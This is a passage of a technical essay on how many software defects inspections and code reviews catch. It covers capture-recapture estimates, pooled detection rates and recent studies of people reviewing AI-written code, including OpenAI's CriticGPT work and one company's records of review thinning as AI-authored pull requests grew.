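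The second inspection also found fewer defects per person-hour, 0.53 compared with 0.82 for the first, according to the later paper. Biffl and colleagues still calculated, on conservative assumptions, that most teams' second inspections saved more than they cost. The participants were students and read a single document, so the gain may not be the same size for professionals inspecting code.

A manager can estimate the total number of defects from the drop in finds between the first and second inspections. If both inspections find the same share of the defects present, and the counts are *a* and then *b*, the total is *a*² ÷ (*a* − *b*). Counts of 45 and 20 give a total of 81, of which 16 remain. The Vienna figures correspond to the same counts out of a true total of 100, so 35 remained, more than twice the estimate. The estimate was too low because the second inspection found a smaller share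 of the defects present than the first did.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

Capture-recapture comes from biology. To estimate the number of deer in a forest, biologists catch some, mark them and release them, then later catch a new sample and count how many are marked. Software engineers treat defects as the animals and each inspector as a day of trapping. In 1972 Harlan Mills applied the idea to testing by adding artificial defects to programs. About 20 years later, researchers at AT&T applied it to the separate lists that inspectors make during preparation.

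The basic formula is short, and Nalbant (2005), in *An Evaluation of the Reinspection Decision Policies for Software Code Inspections*, sets out the reasoning. Suppose that an item contains *N* defects, that one reviewer finds *n*₁ of them and another finds *n*₂, and that *m* defects appear on both lists. The first reviewer's detection rate is *n*₁ ÷ *N*, which is unknown because *N* is unknown. But the defects on the second reviewer's list are a sample of all the defects, and the first reviewer found *m* of those *n*₂. If the sample is a fair one, the two shares are equal:

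*m* ÷ *n*₂ = *n*₁ ÷ *N*, so *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 defects and a second finds 15, with 10 in common. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15, or two thirds. If the first reviewer also found two thirds of all the defects, the total is 30. The two lists together contain 25 different defects (20 + 15 − 10), so about 5 are missing from both.

The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With the same two lists of 20 and 15, it changes as follows:

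| Defects in common | Known defects | Estimated total | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 23 | 25 | 2 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 6 | 29 | 50 | 21 |
| 0 | 35 | No estimate | No estimate |

Chance alone can change the overlap by several defects. In the example with 10 defects in common, a standard formula for the sampling error gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 23 to 36 for the total. Since the reviewers have already found 25 defects, they may have missed anywhere from none to 11.

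The method also requires the reviewers to read the same version and not share their findings. Someone must then match the two lists, because reviewers may describe the same defect in different words or report it on different pages. Missed matches make the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

The inspection meeting provides a partial check on the estimate. At AT&T, a median of 30 percent of the defects first came up at the meeting, so they were on nobody's list. If the estimate based on the lists is 5 missing defects and inspectors then find 7 new ones at the meeting, the estimate was too low.

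### Why easy defects make the estimate too low

The formula assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to find each defect. But some defects are easier to find than others, as Basili and Selby's results for different kinds of defect showed. The easy ones appear on both lists and increase the overlap, so the analyst concludes that the reviewers have found nearly everything.

Suppose an item contains 50 easy defects, each of which a reviewer has an 80 percent chance of finding, and 50 hard ones with a 20 percent chance. Two equally good reviewers then have these results on average:

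| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each reviewer | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Found by at least one | 48 | 18 | 66 |
| Missed by both | 2 | 32 | 34 |

In a document with 100 defects, two reviewers each find 50, including 34 that both find. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74 defects. Since the reviewers have found 66 between them, the analyst expects 8 more, but 34 remain. The pair appears to have found 90 percent of the defects when it actually found 66 percent. If all the defects had been equally hard to find, with each reviewer having a 50 percent chance of catching each one, the expected overlap would have been 25, giving an estimate of 100.

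In the same example, each reviewer misses half the defects. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss a quarter of the defects, or 25, but they miss 34 because they tend to miss the same ones. Wagner, following Littlewood and colleagues, describes this with the covariance of the difficulties, where a defect's difficulty is the chance that a given check misses it. The share of defects that both checks miss is the product of their average miss rates plus this covariance, here 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34.

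The covariance is positive when both reviewers struggle with the same defects, zero when their difficulties are unrelated, and negative when each is good at finding what the other overlooks. Two reviewers with different specialities could therefore find few of the same defects, and the formula would overestimate the total. This may partly explain what happened at AT&T, although its reviewers had no assigned specialities.

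Some defects may be impossible to find by reading, for example because they depend on how a piece of hardware behaves. These defects never appear on any inspector's list, so capture-recapture estimates, which are based on those lists, can at best give the number of defects that inspectors could have found.

### How accurate the estimates were

The first researchers to use the method on inspections didn't know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors said yes, but this is a weak test because they didn't know about the defects they had missed. Claes Wohlin and colleagues later tested the method on documents with known spelling and grammar errors, and the basic estimates were too low.

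Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, ran a more thorough test with data from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in which software professionals each read requirements documents alone. The eight documents, counting revised versions separately, each had 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight readers. For each document, the researchers formed every possible team of two to six readers, estimated the total number of defects from the team's lists, and compared the estimate with the known number.

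They tested six formulas. Some allow reviewers to differ in skill, some allow defects to differ in difficulty, and one allows both. The formula they recommend, the jackknife, allows for differences in difficulty by using the number of defects found by just one inspector. In its simplest form, with *k* inspectors, it adds (*k* − 1) ÷ *k* of those defects to the number already known. If four inspectors find 25 defects, and 12 of them are on only one list, the estimate is 25 + 9 = 34. For the two reviewers in the example of easy and hard defects, it gives 82 instead of 74, still well short of 100.

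The estimates were also generally too low in the NASA data. Briand and colleagues wanted a median error of no more than 20 percent and no extreme errors, and no formula met that standard with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the jackknife's median estimate was 27 percent below the true total. Other formulas came closer on average but were sometimes far off, and one estimate was 15 times the true number. With four or more inspectors, the formulas that allow for some defects being harder to find than others gave the best median results, though individual estimates still varied widely.

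This general underestimation is evidence that readers tended to miss the same defects, because the basic formulas would not have been consistently too low if readers had missed defects independently. Formulas that allow for hard and easy defects did better, which suggests the same cause. The true shortfall may also be larger than the figures show, because the known defects in the NASA documents were only those that developers had discovered in later phases.

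Many inspections have fewer than four independent inspectors. Fagan's team of four includes the designer and the coder, who wrote the material, which leaves two people with a fresh view. The estimates also depend on the number of defects, and improved most as it rose from 6 to 12. An AT&T unit in which a team found about four defects was too small for the method, even where the inspectors' lists overlapped.

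Suppose three inspectors find 18 of 30 defects. An estimate that is 27 percent too low puts the total at about 22, so the manager expects 4 more defects when 12 remain. Briand and colleagues tried to correct the formulas using the formulas' average error in earlier inspections, but found that this approach had theoretical limits, which the data confirmed.

A simpler method is to ask the inspectors to estimate what share of the defects they found. When Khaled El Emam and colleagues asked developers to do this, the median error was zero. That means overestimates and underestimates were about equally common, but individual estimates could still have been far off. Basili and Selby's professionals overestimated on average, thinking they had found 75 percent of the defects when they had found 50 percent.

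These estimates matter most when a team has to decide whether to inspect again. Nalbant simulated many decision rules for code inspections and recommended a second inspection when the estimated detection rate for major defects is below about 75 percent. In the simulation, this worked better than always or never inspecting again. However, the rule can fail if the estimate is wrong. The three inspectors who found 18 of 30 defects had a true detection rate of 60 percent, but the low estimate of the total would put it at 82 percent. If those were all major defects, the document would pass without a second inspection.

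## How much people catch when they review AI-written code and documents

The detection rates for formal inspections come from material that people wrote. AI systems now write most new code at some companies, and people usually check it in ordinary code review, which is lighter than inspection. *Automating Code Review* (2025), a survey of the research literature, describes how formal inspections slowly evolved into this more informal practice. A developer submits a pull request (a proposed change to a program), and one or more colleagues read it, write comments, and approve it or ask for changes. Reviewers don't have to prepare, attend a meeting, or write comments before approving a change.

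Recent experiments provide more evidence about how people treat AI-written code than about how many of its defects they find. In two of them, researchers planted defects to study bias and attention rather than detection. The most direct count comes from 14 programming sessions, in which only 2 participants caught security flaws without having them pointed out.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

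The largest experiment took place at Microsoft in October and November 2025. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 software engineers each review the same four short programs. Three of the programs came from earlier experiments on code review and contained eight planted bugs in total. The fourth, a tic-tac-toe game written by an AI, had no planted bugs. The researchers randomly assigned each program one label describing the author as a junior or a very senior engineer and another stating whether the author had used AI.

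The AI label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author. The senior label raised both ratings, though the code was identical.

The experiment had eight planted bugs and 447 engineers, giving 3,576 chances to find a bug. Butler and colleagues analysed the ratings, a hiring recommendation and the number of comments, none of which measures the share of bugs found. They changed their procedure halfway through because some engineers left no comments at all, even on programs with planted bugs. Later participants had to write at least one comment per program, but a remark about a variable name would satisfy that rule even if the engineer had missed the bug.

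Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code before October 2021, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked longer at a passage when it was labelled this way, up to 60 percent longer for the more complex code. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a sign of thoroughness, stayed about the same.

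Khojah and colleagues planted two to four faults in a typical file to make the task realistic. They told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and they didn't evaluate how many faults people found. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, so the AI label may improve detection a little. But people also look longer at code they find hard to understand.

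*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a third experiment, in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed revision. They varied the complexity of the code and whether the label named a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Acceptance rates aren't comparable with detection rates, because a developer who guesses will reject about half of the faulty revisions without finding any fault.

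The count of 2 in 14 comes from *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which describes programmers working with AI coding assistants. One participant read an AI-written function for updating user profiles and immediately saw that it took the user's identity from data the user sends, so anyone could have changed anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were more security concerns, and its answer included a type of attack the participant had not considered. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that contained vulnerabilities.

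Two of the 14 participants caught a flaw, or 14 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 40 percent. Only one of the two found it by reading. This figure counts people, so it can't be read as the share of flaws caught. The participants were also writing software with an assistant, which is a different job from reviewing a colleague's pull request. The figure is low partly because some participants never looked for security flaws, so it is weak evidence of what a reviewer with a security checklist would find.

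### Ordinary code review with and without an AI's list

Most of what reviewers report in ordinary code review doesn't affect how the program runs, so researchers who plant defects to study it must decide what counts as a defect. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, cite an earlier finding that 77 percent of the issues reviewers raise concern maintainability, such as poor documentation or clumsy structure. They planted a similar mix of 48 issues, of which about 14 were functional defects and the rest were problems like duplicated code or a comment that doesn't match the program. They left out obvious faults, such as crashes, because a developer would probably have caught these before asking for a review.

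The 12 programs were 75 to 528 lines long, and the 29 reviewers had on average 11 years of programming experience. Each reviewer worked under up to three conditions:

- without any AI help
- with a review that ChatGPT had written
- with a review that listed every planted issue, which the researchers presented as the work of an AI

The reviewers produced 72 reviews in just over 50 hours, or about 42 minutes each. Those who started from ChatGPT's review found more minor issues than those who worked alone, but no more serious ones. They kept 89 percent of the issues ChatGPT raised and mostly looked at the places it pointed to. Reviewers who worked alone commented on a much wider range of places.

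That behaviour affects how many defects an AI reviewer and a human reviewer find together. Suppose each finds half of the defects when working separately. If their misses are independent, together they find 75 percent. If the human only checks the AI's list and keeps 89 percent of it, the pair finds about 45 percent, slightly less than either would alone. In practice, reviewers fall somewhere between the two cases because they look at some code that the AI hasn't flagged.

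AI help didn't save time either, even when the list was complete, because reviewers still had to check each comment against the code. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes a similar result at a company that adopted an AI review tool. Developers marked 73.8 percent of the tool's comments as resolved, but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The 73.8 percent figure doesn't measure real defects, because "resolved" means a developer dealt with the comment, and some of the comments were wrong or irrelevant.

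AI assistance did raise the number of defects found in an experiment on testing, where people run the program rather than only read it. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), participants tested a program with 38 known defects. Those with an AI model found 6.5 on average (17 percent), and those without one found 3.7 (10 percent). Individuals varied as widely as in the classic experiments on reading. One person with AI support found 22 defects and another found none, as did 7 people in the group without it.

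### OpenAI's experiment of 2024 and what followed

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI, is the best-known comparison of human and AI reviewers on AI-written code. OpenAI trains its models on human ratings, so its researchers wanted to know whether people could still judge ChatGPT's answers. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into answers containing Python code and wrote down what each bug was. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the altered code. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per answer.

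The contractors caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. If anything, the way the bugs were chosen put the AI reviewers at a disadvantage. The contractors who inserted the bugs were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly.

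McAleese and colleagues read some of the human reviews to find out why people did worse than the models. The main reason was that people wrote fewer comments. Some also didn't know a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to see. The researchers consider it "surely possible" to find people who would outperform the models, but they describe the contractors as representative of those OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

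AI reviewers also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false reports. Tufano and colleagues found that developers who started from an AI's list didn't find a greater number of serious issues, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Tufano's team used ChatGPT with a one-sentence request, while OpenAI used a model trained for the task. People had inserted OpenAI's bugs and made them serious and hard to see, while most of Tufano's issues concerned maintainability.

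The OpenAI experiment is also one of the few to cover answers that weren't code. The researchers had CriticGPT look for problems in answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 percent of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6 percent of the time.

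The gap between 6 and 24 percent suggests that two people reading the same answer tend to overlook the same faults, but it may exaggerate the benefit of the critique. The 24 percent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and those were probably worse than average. Contractors may also have accepted persuasive critiques of answers that were sound.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models are much better at writing and reviewing code. The answers were also short, while coding agents now make changes across whole programs. McAleese and colleagues warn that they did not study bugs spread across many lines or several files.

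Later work on AI reviewers has moved closer to those conditions. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tests AI models on 90 code changes that other AI agents submitted to a benchmark of programming problems. Sixty of the changes had passed the benchmark's own tests but failed a stricter set. Because the mistakes arose naturally, there is no doubt about whether they resemble real bugs, as there is with planted ones. But the researchers had to recheck every label after collecting their data and depart from their original plan to correct them, so the known total still depended on somebody's judgement, as it did in Myers's experiment.

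The reviewers in that test are AI models, so it doesn't measure how many of the 60 wrong changes a person would notice. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) also used AI reviewers, which checked sets of five short functions with one planted bug in each function. One of the models, Claude, caught all five textbook mistakes, such as a loop that ends one step too early, in every run. The models caught anywhere from none to all of the bugs that broke a convention of a particular trade. In one of these, an aircraft maintenance program called for service only when the plane had exceeded its limits on both flying hours and number of flights, when exceeding either should have been enough. Nothing in the code looks wrong, so a human reviewer who doesn't know the rule would presumably miss the bug too.

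The experiments with human reviewers differ in almost every respect, as the table shows.

| Study | People | Material | What it shows about detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and colleagues | 447 engineers | Four short programs, eight planted bugs | Some left no comment on programs with bugs |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | Four files of about 77 lines, up to 10 minutes each | Not measured |
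| *From Preventive to Reactive* | 14 programmers | Code written with an AI assistant | 2 people caught unstated security flaws |
| Tufano and colleagues | 29 developers | 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines, 48 planted issues | No more serious issues found with an AI's review |
| McAleese and colleagues | Paid contractors | Short answers with inserted bugs, median 50 minutes each | Fewer bugs caught than by AI reviewers |

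### One company's records

Experiments can't show how people review when AI tools double the amount of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double the number of merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the program) per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, more than double the 21.2 of early 2025. The company labelled about 90 percent of them as AI-authored.

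The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
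| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its original level. If the shares and the total have the same starting point, the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 percent of the original volume to 32 percent of the larger one, and the number without a written comment from a person roughly quadrupled.

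Reviewers normally write down the defects they find, so they can't have reported defects in more than about 21 percent of pull requests. This limit isn't a detection rate, because reviewers may have chosen to comment on the largest and riskiest changes, which would contain more than 21 percent of the defects. Some of the silent approvals also came from people who read carefully and found nothing wrong.

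When people did review AI-authored work, they appear to have taken it at least as seriously as other work. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, AI-authored ones received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to merging. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that AI agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, though those of four of the five agents also drew more comments. The researchers suggest that agents may get smaller and better-defined tasks, which would shorten reviews without making them less careful.

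### Why a flat revert rate doesn't show that detection held up

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly as people reviewed less. They describe the merge rate as "essentially flat", though the share of pull requests that never merged rose from 9 to 15 percent. They interpret the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out harm to quality. They don't claim that reviewers, or the AI tools that partly replaced them, caught defects as well as before.

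The merge rate is the weaker of the two measures because reviewers decide which changes merge. If they stop looking closely, more faulty changes pass and the merge rate stays high.

A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem after merging, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change instead of writing a fix. Programmers who can fix a defect quickly with AI have less reason to revert.

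Developers may have been doing just that. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown by a factor of 2.6, against 1.8 for all pull requests. The share of bug fixes would have risen by more than 40 percent. The researchers can't tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones, and they sorted pull requests by title, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do.

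They also checked whether developers who merged an AI-authored change tended to submit a bug fix to the same codebase within 7 or 14 days. Bug fixes were no more common than new features in either period. This check would miss repairs made by a colleague or in another codebase, and any defect that took more than two weeks to appear.

Reverts can also miss defects that take time to appear. The share of AI-authored pull requests rose most steeply after a new version of Claude came out in November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so much of the AI-written code had been in use for less than six months. Jones's 90-day limit on counting customer reports creates the same bias. The company offers its software as an online service, so its users probably encounter new defects sooner than customers who install each release themselves, but rare conditions still take time to arise.

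The revert figure is also hard to interpret, because he and colleagues measured whether a pull request is itself a revert, not whether it was later reverted. A tool that helps people write many more new features will lower the share of reverts even if each feature is as likely as before to need undoing later. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests.

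Even a perfect count of escaped defects would not give the detection rate, because the number that escape also depends on how many defects the code contained. Suppose people write code with 100 defects and reviewers catch 50. If an AI writes the same features with 70 defects and reviewers catch 20, 50 defects escape in both cases, but the detection rate has fallen from 50 to 29 percent. If the AI-written code instead contained more defects than the code it replaced, a stable number of escapes would mean that detection had improved.

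To measure how much reviewers catch at a company like this, several people could separately search a random sample of merged pull requests for defects. Comparing their lists with the original reviewers' comments would give a detection rate, or at least an upper limit on it.

### How thinly people review at other organisations

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this share barely changed over the study period. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use.

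Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36 percent of its early-2024 level for pull requests with detected AI use and to 46 percent for those without it. Undetected AI use may account for part of the second group's drop, since the researchers could detect AI in only 17 percent of pull requests by the end. Like JPL's defects per page, comments per line can fall because the code improves or because people read it less carefully. A drop of more than half within two and a half years is hard to explain by better code alone, particularly as AI tools tend to produce longer changes.

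In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) covers, most pull requests that people and AI produced together were closed without an explicit review. Developers who weren't regular owners of the code submitted 67.5 percent of them. Projects approved these developers' AI-assisted contributions faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members, the reverse of the pattern for purely human work. This is worrying because these developers are the least likely to notice that the AI has broken one of the project's unwritten rules.

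### Differences from a formal inspection

None of these studies used formal inspection teams, so they give no detection rate for formal inspection of AI output. Applying the published inspection rates to AI-written work means ignoring several differences, most of which probably lower the rate.

AI-written code may have no author who can explain it, because the person who submits it may not have read it closely or decided how it works. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review of AI-authored code for 29.3 percent of them, compared with 14.6 percent for human-authored code.

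The loss is only partial. Nobody in the room wrote the code, so IBM's worry about authors reading out their own work doesn't apply. Reviewers can also use the prompt, the instructions given to the AI, in place of a specification. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 32 practitioners did this, either checking the code against the prompt or treating the prompt as documentation. But a prompt is usually much shorter than a specification, so reviewers can't use it to find every omission.

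Reviewers in Khojah's and Tufano's experiments also read faster than Fagan's rate of 100 to 150 statements an hour for systems programs. A practitioner in Khojah's experiment who used the full ten minutes on a file read about 460 lines an hour, and the reviewers in Tufano's read roughly 360. Those counts include comments and blank lines, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Doubling the load on each reviewer, as happened at the company in He's study, pushes people to read even faster or not read at all.

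Spending more time on a review doesn't guarantee better results. OpenAI's contractors spent about 50 minutes on answers that were typically short, a slower pace than most code review, but the AI reviewers still caught more bugs. The contractors lacked the other parts of an inspection, including colleagues, a checklist and a meeting where they could question each other.

Inspectors start preparing for a formal inspection by studying the specification or design, and they learn which errors recent inspections found. Butler's engineers saw a short program and a brief description of the change, and Khojah's practitioners saw a single file without tests. A reviewer in either position can judge whether the code is consistent with itself but often can't tell whether it does what the company needs. An inspector would need the specification to catch a defect like the aircraft maintenance bug.

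AI tools also write fluent, conventional code with tidy explanations, which people may mistake for correctness. Rahman's respondents said plausible code was difficult to validate when they lacked reliable context. Inspectors have always had to look past neat layout, but they could once use clumsy writing as a clue to where a programmer had been confused. None of the experiments isolates the effect of fluency. Butler and Khojah changed only the label on the code, so their results concern what people believe about the author, not how the code reads.

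Reviewers' trust in AI could raise or lower the number of defects they catch. In the survey, 64.9 percent said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones, and 61.1 percent said they required more evidence before approving them. About 44 percent said they would block an AI-authored change if some uncertainty remained, compared with 19 percent for a human-authored one. If reviewers behaved this way, they would probably catch more defects in AI-written code than in human-written code.

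People's reports of their own reviewing are weak evidence, though, as the overconfident professionals in Basili and Selby's study showed. In the Microsoft experiment, where 98 percent of the engineers used AI to write code themselves, the AI label made no measurable difference to the ratings or the number of comments. Some engineers may have overlooked the label in the short description of the change. Distrust may also fade as AI tools become familiar. Butler and colleagues summarise a study by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company, in which only reviewers who had not adopted AI tools themselves rated authors who used AI as less competent.

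Some of these handicaps would disappear if a company formally inspected AI-written code. The inspectors would have the specification and time to prepare, they would read at a proper speed, and the person who prompted the AI could attend in the author's place. It would still be unclear whether defects in AI-written code are harder to see than those in human-written code.

Long AI-written reports and answers raise the same problem, but there is less evidence about it. In the OpenAI test of "flawless" answers, a second reader rarely overturned a first reader's verdict, but nobody planted errors in those answers, so the total number of errors is unknown. The closest inspection result comes from student teams in Vienna, who found roughly 45 percent of the defects in a requirements document on their first reading. Reviewers can compare a requirements document with the customer's needs, but a reader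 of a long report must check each claim against its source, and find a source first if the report gives none.

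## Why the measured rates differ so widely

Researchers have pooled the published detection rates at least three times, and their typical values differ by up to a factor of two. Briand and colleagues took 57 percent as the most likely rate for both design and code inspections. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, a short magazine column, put the median for peer reviews at around 60 percent. Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, the conference version of his survey, found a median of 30 percent.

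| Pool | What it covers | Lowest | Typical | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briand and colleagues | Design inspections | 25% | 57% (most likely) | 84% |
| Briand and colleagues | Code inspections | 19% | 57% (most likely) | 70% |
| Boehm and Basili | Peer reviews | 31% | About 60% (median) | 93% |
| Wagner | Inspections and other reading | 8.5% | 30% (median), 34% (mean) | 92.7% |

Most of the difference between 30 and 60 percent comes from which studies were chosen. Rates also vary within each pool of studies, for several other possible reasons that can be roughly tested against the individual cases.

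### What went into each pool

Wagner wanted typical values for a model of what it costs to find defects. He counted all kinds of document reading as inspection and gave every value equal weight, because he often didn't know how many people or defects lay behind it. The longer version of Wagner's survey lists the values. There are 36 if a range such as "60 to 70 percent" counts once, at its midpoint, and they fall into three groups:

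| Origin | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Companies (Jones, Hewlett-Packard, the Space Shuttle) | 3 | 73% |
| Experiments | 17 | 39% |
| One more experiment, split by reader group and reading time | 16 | 15% |
| All | 36 | 31% |

Wagner's own mean is 34 percent, so he must have counted slightly differently. Either way, one experiment supplies nearly half the values, and without it the mean would be about 44 percent.

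That experiment, reported in Biffl and Halling's *Investigating the defect detection effectiveness and cost benefit of nominal inspection teams* (2003), studied how reading method, team size and hours spent affect the number of defects found. Some people read with a checklist, and others as a user, designer or tester would. For each group, Wagner gives one figure for every two hours of reading time, up to eight hours. The checklist readers' figures are 8.5, 17.7, 20.9 and 19.5 percent.

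These percentages can't be running totals, because the last is lower than the one before. They may be the shares found in successive two-hour periods, in which case a person found about 67 percent in eight hours. Or they may be averages for people who stopped reading within each period, in which case even those who read longest found only about 20 percent. In both cases, the lowest figure in the pool, 8.5 percent, appears to be what individuals found in their first two hours or less.

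The highest rate, 92.7 percent, combines two figures from the Space Shuttle's software. Inspections before a build found 85.4 percent of all defects, and other inspections found another 7.3 percent. Wagner lists 7.2 percent for testing on the same project. The three shares add up to 99.9 percent, so almost none of the defects counted were found after testing.

The 7.2 percent is also the lowest value for testing in Wagner's pool, and it comes from the project with the best result for inspection. It is low because it is a share of all the project's defects, and the inspectors had left only 7.3 percent for the testers, who found nearly all of them.

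The pool also counts some work more than once. The two sets of results from Vienna probably describe the same experiment, and Wagner credits two different sets of three reading rates to Basili and Selby. He accepts that combining figures without their context is open to criticism, and says he only wanted rules of thumb. But he uses the combined figures to conclude that defects are harder to find by inspection than by testing, and the 16 values from one experiment considerably widen the gap between the two.

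Briand and colleagues were more selective, using the lowest and highest rates as limits and averaging the rest. For code inspections, they seem to have averaged Hewlett-Packard's 60 to 70 percent, Collofello and Woodfield's 64, IBM Rochester's 60, a figure from Jones and the 38 percent from Myers's experiment. If so, their average of 57 percent implies that Jones's figure was about 58. Without Myers's result, the average would be about 62 percent.

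The 57 percent for design inspections is the midpoint of only two numbers, Collofello and Woodfield's 54 percent and an industry average from Jones, which must have been about 60.

Their "most likely" rate is also higher than their model's average. They treated the lowest, most likely and highest rates as the corners of a triangular probability distribution, whose mean is the average of the three rates, or 55 percent for design inspections and 49 percent for code inspections.

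Boehm and Basili don't name the studies behind their range of 31 to 93 percent, though the upper end matches Fagan's figure for IBM Respond. They explain that the rate depends partly on the number and type of reviews, so the range probably includes both single reviews and combinations of several. People who repeat the claim tend to drop the range. For example, *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) cites Boehm and Basili for only the 60 percent figure.

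### One reader, one team or two inspections

The Vienna experiments give the clearest measure of how much a second inspection adds, because the same teams read the same document. One inspection found about 45 percent of the defects, and two found about 65 percent.

Fagan's 82 percent for Aetna is high partly because it combines two inspections, which probably found between 58 and 72 percent each. Quoting a combined rate as the rate for one inspection therefore overstates the single-inspection rate by 10 to 25 points.

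The difference between one reader and a team is harder to see, because the experiments used different programs and reading techniques. In another experiment that Wagner lists, individual readers found 52 percent of the defects, about the same share as Basili and Selby's readers and more than Myers's teams.

The averaging method has a smaller effect. Briand and colleagues point out that some authors calculate one rate for a whole project, while others average the rates of its separate documents. For the professionals Basili and Selby studied, the choice of average changed the rate for reading by about 5 percentage points.

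### Undiscovered defects

If inspectors find a share *p* of the defects, and testers and users later find a share *q* of what is left, the calculated detection rate is:

*p* ÷ (*p* + *q* × (1 − *p*))

The weaker the later checks, the better the inspection looks:

| True rate | Later checks find 20% of the rest | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 57% | 43% |
| 60% | 88% | 75% | 63% |

A company can report that an inspection caught 77 percent of defects when it caught only 40 percent, if poor testing and few users leave many of the others unfound. This explanation fits some of the cases. The counts for Bull HN, Cardiac Pacemakers and the Space Shuttle all appear to have stopped before the software had seen much use, and their rates are 70 percent or higher. But Fagan's counts covered six months of use at Aetna and the life of the product at IBM Respond, and those rates are 82 and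 93 percent.

Users may not find all the remaining defects even after long use, because defects differ enormously in how often they cause trouble. Edward Adams of IBM published the classic data on this in 1984. Wagner summarises the failure probabilities as a geometric progression, in which each defect, ranked from most to least troublesome, causes failures a fixed fraction as often as the one before. NASA studies and Siemens data show the same pattern. Boehm and Basili cite an analysis of nine large IBM products, most likely Adams's, in which about 0.3 percent of the defects accounted for about 90 percent of the downtime.

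Suppose a product ships with ten defects. In the first 90 days, its users together run into the most common one ten times on average, and into each of the others a third as often as the one before. The second then causes about three failures, the third about one, and the tenth has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of appearing. On average, users run into three of the ten defects. Ten times as much use would raise that only to five. Customer reports therefore undercount the remaining defects even when a company has many customers and waits a long time.

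Inspectors don't depend on failures, since they can notice a mistake in a branch that the program almost never takes. They get credit for the rare defects they find, but nobody ever discovers most of the rare ones they miss. Take a program with 30 defects that cause frequent failures and 70 that almost never do, and inspectors who find 60 percent of each:

| | Frequent | Rare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
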